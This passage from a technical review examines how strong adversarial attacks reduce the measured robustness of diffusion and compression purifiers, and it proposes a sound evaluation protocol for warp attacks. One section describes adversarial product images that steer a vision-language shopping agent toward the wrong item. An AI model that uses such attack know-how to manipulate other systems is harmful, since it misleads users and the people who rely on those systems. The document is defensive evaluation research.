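If ρ is 0.1, this gives 0.32 for one run, 0.73 for 10, 0.83 for 20 and 0.97 for 128. An attacker who averages too few runs moves largely at random, which makes the purifier look robust. Yuezhang and Wei's experiment with fixed randomness showed how much of DiffPure's accuracy can depend on this.

Averaging gradients over runs can fail even when the gradients are perfect. Suppose the attacker can fool half of the runs by moving the image in one direction in pixel space, and the other half by moving it in the opposite direction. The gradients cancel, so the attacker stays in the middle and fools none of the runs. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gradient dilemma and proves that it occurs if the best perturbations for two groups of runs are far enough apart.

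Their attack looks for the largest group of runs that a single perturbation can fool. At each step, it estimates how likely each run is to belong to that group and weights the run's gradient accordingly. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purified images and passes the result back through one representative run. This takes about a tenth as long as backpropagating through all ten runs, but leaves DiffPure's average accuracy about 3.5 points higher than exact gradients would.

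### One purification per image

Many evaluations purify each finished adversarial image once and record the label. This gives a fair estimate of average accuracy but doesn't show how errors are distributed across images. The measured accuracy is 50% whether every image fails on half of its runs or half of the images always fail and the rest never do. An attacker who can submit each image ten times would succeed on 99.9% of the images in the first case, but only 50% in the second.

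Wang and colleagues found that 46.3% of attacked images were mislabelled on some of DiffPure's runs but not on others. They therefore report both the average accuracy over ten runs and the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images labelled correctly on all ten. Worst-case accuracy suits a login system, where an attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once, while the average suits a system that processes each image once.

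Worst-case accuracy should be compared with clean accuracy measured the same way. Without an attack, DiffPure's accuracy averaged 90.98%, but it classified only 76.56% of images correctly on all ten runs.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) proposes that the defender purify each image several times and take a majority vote over the predicted labels. Suppose an image is misclassified on 30% of runs, always with the same wrong label. In ten runs, at least one will be wrong 97% of the time, but the wrong label will win a majority only 5% of the time. To defeat a large vote reliably, the attacker has to raise the misclassification rate above half. Voting multiplies the computation needed for purification by the number of runs.

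### How DiffPure's accuracy fell

The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under additive perturbations of up to 8/255. Wang and colleagues tested 512 images with up to 150 attack steps. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images with 100 steps, except for their single-run figure, which comes from a 10-step attack.

| Evaluation | Attack | Single run or average | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
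|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% | – | – |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate gradients | 46.84% | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffAttack | 57.60% | 33.79% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 48.05% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | DiffHammer, corrected gradients | – | 10.16% | 38.28% |

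The gradients seem to matter more than DiffAttack's extra loss, since plain projected gradient descent was more effective than DiffAttack in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Kassis and colleagues traced part of the remaining robustness to faults in earlier gradient code. In some implementations, rounding made the denoising network run at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. Standard attack software also purified its samples one at a time, which led researchers to average too few. Their own code processes up to 128 runs in parallel on CIFAR-10. With corrected gradients, worst-case accuracy was 17.19%, compared with 31.05% for projected gradient descent in Wang and colleagues' tests. (Kassis and colleagues give the earlier figure as 36.91%, but in *DiffHammer* that number belongs to a different purifier.)

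Kassis and colleagues also conclude that accurate gradients make DiffHammer's weighting unnecessary. The majority-vote results support this, because the two attacks differ by only three images. The worst-case results differ by 18 images out of 256. Kassis and colleagues attribute this gap to chance, but it is large for chance alone, so the weighting may still help an attacker who needs only one success.

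The worst-case figures probably overstate the power of the attacks. Both teams repeat the ten-run test throughout the attack and count an image as broken if any test finds an error. A 100-step attack can therefore give an image 1,000 chances to fail, and even with an error rate of 0.1% per run, 63% of images would fail at least once. A proper control would put randomly perturbed images through the same number of tests. Majority voting is much less sensitive to rare errors, so the 39.45% is a better measure of how far the attack shifts the purifier's output.

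### The denoiser as a target

The usual argument for DiffPure assumes that its score network correctly points towards more probable images. Kassis and colleagues object that the score network is a trained model with errors and that the attacker controls its input. An attacker who backpropagates through the whole chain can find changes that lead the denoising steps towards the wrong class. They support this with a theorem that expresses the attack's gradient as an average over denoising paths, each of which depends on the score network.

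The theorem proves less than the paper claims. It treats the network's parameters as functions of the attacker's image, although they stay fixed during an attack. Without that assumption, the theorem shows only that the distribution of purified images depends on the input, so an attacker can use gradients to change it. This doesn't show that the purified images are unnatural, since even a perfect denoiser could turn an attacked image into a natural picture of the wrong class.

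The objection still matters for warps because the edge calculation that predicted which displacements survive DiffPure assumed an accurate denoiser. If attackers can exploit the denoiser's errors, a warp could fool the system even if purification removed most of the displacement. A successful attack with a flow field or a diffeomorphism would therefore not prove that the warp survived purification.

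### Low-frequency changes and smooth warps

Ordinary additive attacks change neighbouring pixels almost independently, and DiffPure's noise hides these changes well. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack whose changes spread over neighbouring pixels. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels, with weights that vary across the image, and smooths an additive change in the same way. The attack keeps the LPIPS distance from the original below 0.05 instead of limiting pixel values. Earlier work associated this threshold with unnoticeable changes.

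This attack defeated majority voting almost completely. On CIFAR-10, with 128 votes per image, two classifiers behind DiffPure had 2.73% and 3.13% accuracy. On ImageNet, three classifiers had 0% accuracy. But the attack's changes are smoother than those of the earlier attacks and are no longer limited to 8/255, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of smoothness and size.

The attack's low-frequency changes and small warps both replace each pixel with a weighted average of nearby ones, which a warp does through bilinear interpolation. If the attack could choose its weights freely, it could reproduce any small warp. But it restricts the averaging according to colour, much as edge-preserving filters do, and an edge can't move unless colours mix across it. The attack therefore probably produces few changes that amount to a warp.

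A smooth flow field changes pixel values most at sharp edges and not at all in uniform patches, so the resulting change in pixel values isn't smooth. A low-frequency perturbation can slightly darken a whole patch of uniform sky, which no warp can do. Both kinds of change may survive purification because natural photographs vary in both their broad shading and the positions of their edges. The low-frequency result is therefore evidence only by analogy that smooth warps survive.

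Kassis and colleagues found that stAdv, a warping attack whose flow fields may fold, did not produce stealthy adversarial examples against majority voting. This counts against the idea that warps pass easily through DiffPure. But stAdv permits jagged displacements, and the edge calculation predicts that DiffPure removes most of those, which would force the attacker to use larger and more visible ones. The result therefore doesn't show whether a smooth diffeomorphism would do better.

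### Realistic reconstructions are harder to attack

Some of a purifier's robustness may be real. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied purifiers that compress an image and then reconstruct it. One of them, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, and at high realism it replaces detail lost in compression, such as leaf texture, with plausible detail. CRDR is deterministic, so randomness can't explain its results. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs under 400 steps of additive projected gradient descent with full gradients.

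| Limit per pixel | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 4/255 | 7.68% | 19.22% |
| 8/255 | 1.52% | 6.46% |
| 16/255 | 0.26% | 1.30% |

High realism also improves clean accuracy, but this doesn't account for the whole difference. At 4/255, the classifier keeps 31% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism.

Räber and colleagues checked whether useless gradients could explain the result. They had explained the apparent robustness of another compression purifier, Hyperprior, which kept 78.84% accuracy at 4/255 under an attack with exact gradients. Replacing those gradients with random numbers made almost no difference, so they were useless to the attacker. When the researchers trained a second network to imitate the purifier and used its gradients instead, accuracy fell to 0.98%. Against realistic CRDR at 4/255, exact gradients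 worked better than the imitation's gradients, which suggests that the exact gradients were informative.

Even so, accuracy depended heavily on the number of attack steps. At 4/255, accuracy with high realism was 36.10% after 10 steps and 19.22% after 400, so stopping at 10 would have made the purifier look nearly twice as robust.

The benefit may not extend to warps. Realistic reconstruction replaces fine texture, which can contain an additive attack, but is meant to preserve the outlines that a warp alters. Räber and colleagues found that successful additive perturbations concentrated along the edges of objects, perhaps because the purifier preserves edges best. Flow fields and diffeomorphisms also change pixels along edges.

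A purifier can also weaken a classifier that is already robust. Realistic CRDR lowered the accuracy of all eleven adversarially trained classifiers that Räber and colleagues tested with it. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier with 60.0% robust accuracy on its own averaged at most 54% when DiffPure purified its inputs, and it classified about 35% of images correctly in all ten runs.

### Purifiers for agents that read screens

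*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tests purification on a software agent instead of a classifier. The agent, built on the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at a web-shop page and chooses one of five products. The attacker adds a visible perturbation of up to 64/255 per pixel to the photograph of a wrong product. The table compares an attacker who knows only the agent's model with one who also attacks through the purifier. DC-4 is a diffusion purifier that uses four denoising steps and adds more noise to the parts of the page the model attends to. DC-4+ also increases the noise on the rest of the page.

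| Purifier | Attacker doesn't know the purifier | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| One fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |

The paper treats the adaptive figures as upper bounds on robustness. Its attack averaged only two runs per step, compared with the 128 that Kassis and colleagues could use. By the formula for averaged gradients, if the gradients from two runs have a similarity of 0.1, their average has a cosine of only 0.43 with the mean over many runs. Noisy gradients may therefore account for part of DC-4+'s 80.8%. Each figure also comes from only 60 pages, so it is uncertain by roughly 10 to 13 points either way.

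After DC-4, a median of 91% of the energy of the low-frequency perturbations remained in the photograph. Yet the agent still chose correctly on 87.5% of pages, even under the most damaging of the several perturbations tried on each page, which included low-frequency ones. So when the attacker doesn't know the purifier, a perturbation can survive almost intact and still lose its effect on the agent's decision. The same could be true of a smooth warp.

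### What this means for the published results on warps

Nan and colleagues report 79.10% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under additive perturbations of up to 8/255. In the stronger evaluations, accuracy was 42% to 48% for a single run and about 39% for a majority vote. Nan and colleagues used a newer diffusion model, so the purifiers aren't identical, but 79.10% is close to the figures Lee and Kim obtained with poor gradients.

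The gap is wider for LM, the likelihood-maximising purifier. Nan and colleagues report 70.12% under the same additive limit, but Wang and colleagues measured an average of 16.15%. Both teams used the same type of diffusion model for LM. Different settings or classifiers might explain a gap of a few points, but probably not one of 54 points.

Nan and colleagues call their attack white-box, but they don't say in the main text or the appendix how they computed gradients through the purifiers, how many steps the attack took, or whether it averaged over runs. If the attack was too weak for additive perturbations, it was probably too weak for flow fields too. In that case, the accuracies they report for DiffPure and NAPPure are upper bounds on the true accuracies under smoothed flow fields, many of which probably fold on CIFAR-10.

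A stronger attack might reduce some purifiers' accuracy more than others'. NAPPure is especially hard to differentiate because each of its 500 rounds follows a gradient through the denoiser, so an attacker needs second derivatives. An evaluation that omits them can overstate robustness. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance, had a reported accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10. When Kassis and colleagues included the gradients through the guidance, its accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% in the worst case. NAPPure's lead over DiffPure could therefore shrink or disappear under exact gradients.

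Nie and colleagues' measurement of 55.0% for DiffPure under stAdv has a similar weakness. They used the adjoint method, which overstated robustness to additive perturbations by 27 points in Lee and Kim's comparison. There is no basis for assuming the same gap for flow fields, but the true figure is probably lower than 55.0%.

### A sound test for diffeomorphic attacks

A test of purification against diffeomorphisms should use only invertible warps. The attacker can search over smooth velocity fields that are zero at the border and reject any warp that fails the determinant check for folds. Researchers should report accuracy at several displacement limits, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 pixels. If accuracy doesn't fall as the limit rises, the search is failing.

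The gradients should pass through the entire purifier, with exact checkpointing. This is feasible even for NAPPure, whose state in each round is 5,120 unknowns with two running averages each, so storing 500 rounds takes only about 31 megabytes per image. The main constraint is time, because one gradient through NAPPure takes about 15 times as much computation as one through DiffPure, by a rough count of network passes.

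Smooth warps also allow a gradient check that additive attacks don't. A velocity field made from the four lowest waves in each direction has only eight coefficients. An attacker can raise and lower each coefficient slightly, run the purifier with the same random numbers each time, and compare the losses. This takes 16 runs and gives an approximate gradient without backpropagation, at about four times the computation of checkpointing. If this gradient disagrees with the one from backpropagation, the backpropagation code is probably wrong. The search should start from many random warps to avoid stopping at a low peak of the loss.

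For a random purifier, the attacker should keep increasing both the number of runs per gradient and the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling. The attacker should also try both DiffHammer's weighting and a plain average.

Scoring should begin only after the attacker has fixed the final warp. The researchers should then purify each warped image at least ten times, with fresh noise each time, and report the average, the worst case and the majority vote. They should run clean images and images warped by random diffeomorphisms of the same size through the same procedure, to separate the errors the attacker causes from those the purifier ordinarily makes. If the attacker may try many warps per image, the random warps should get as many tries. As a further control, the researchers should compute warps against the classifier alone and then purify them, to measure how much the purifier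 helps when the attacker ignores it.

Finally, people should label the warped images without seeing the originals. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reports a small, similar test for additive changes, in which two annotators classified 200 altered product photographs at least as accurately as 100 clean ones. A study of warps should test labelling separately at each displacement limit. A sample of 512 images, as in several of the studies above, would be enough to detect a ten-point difference between purifiers.
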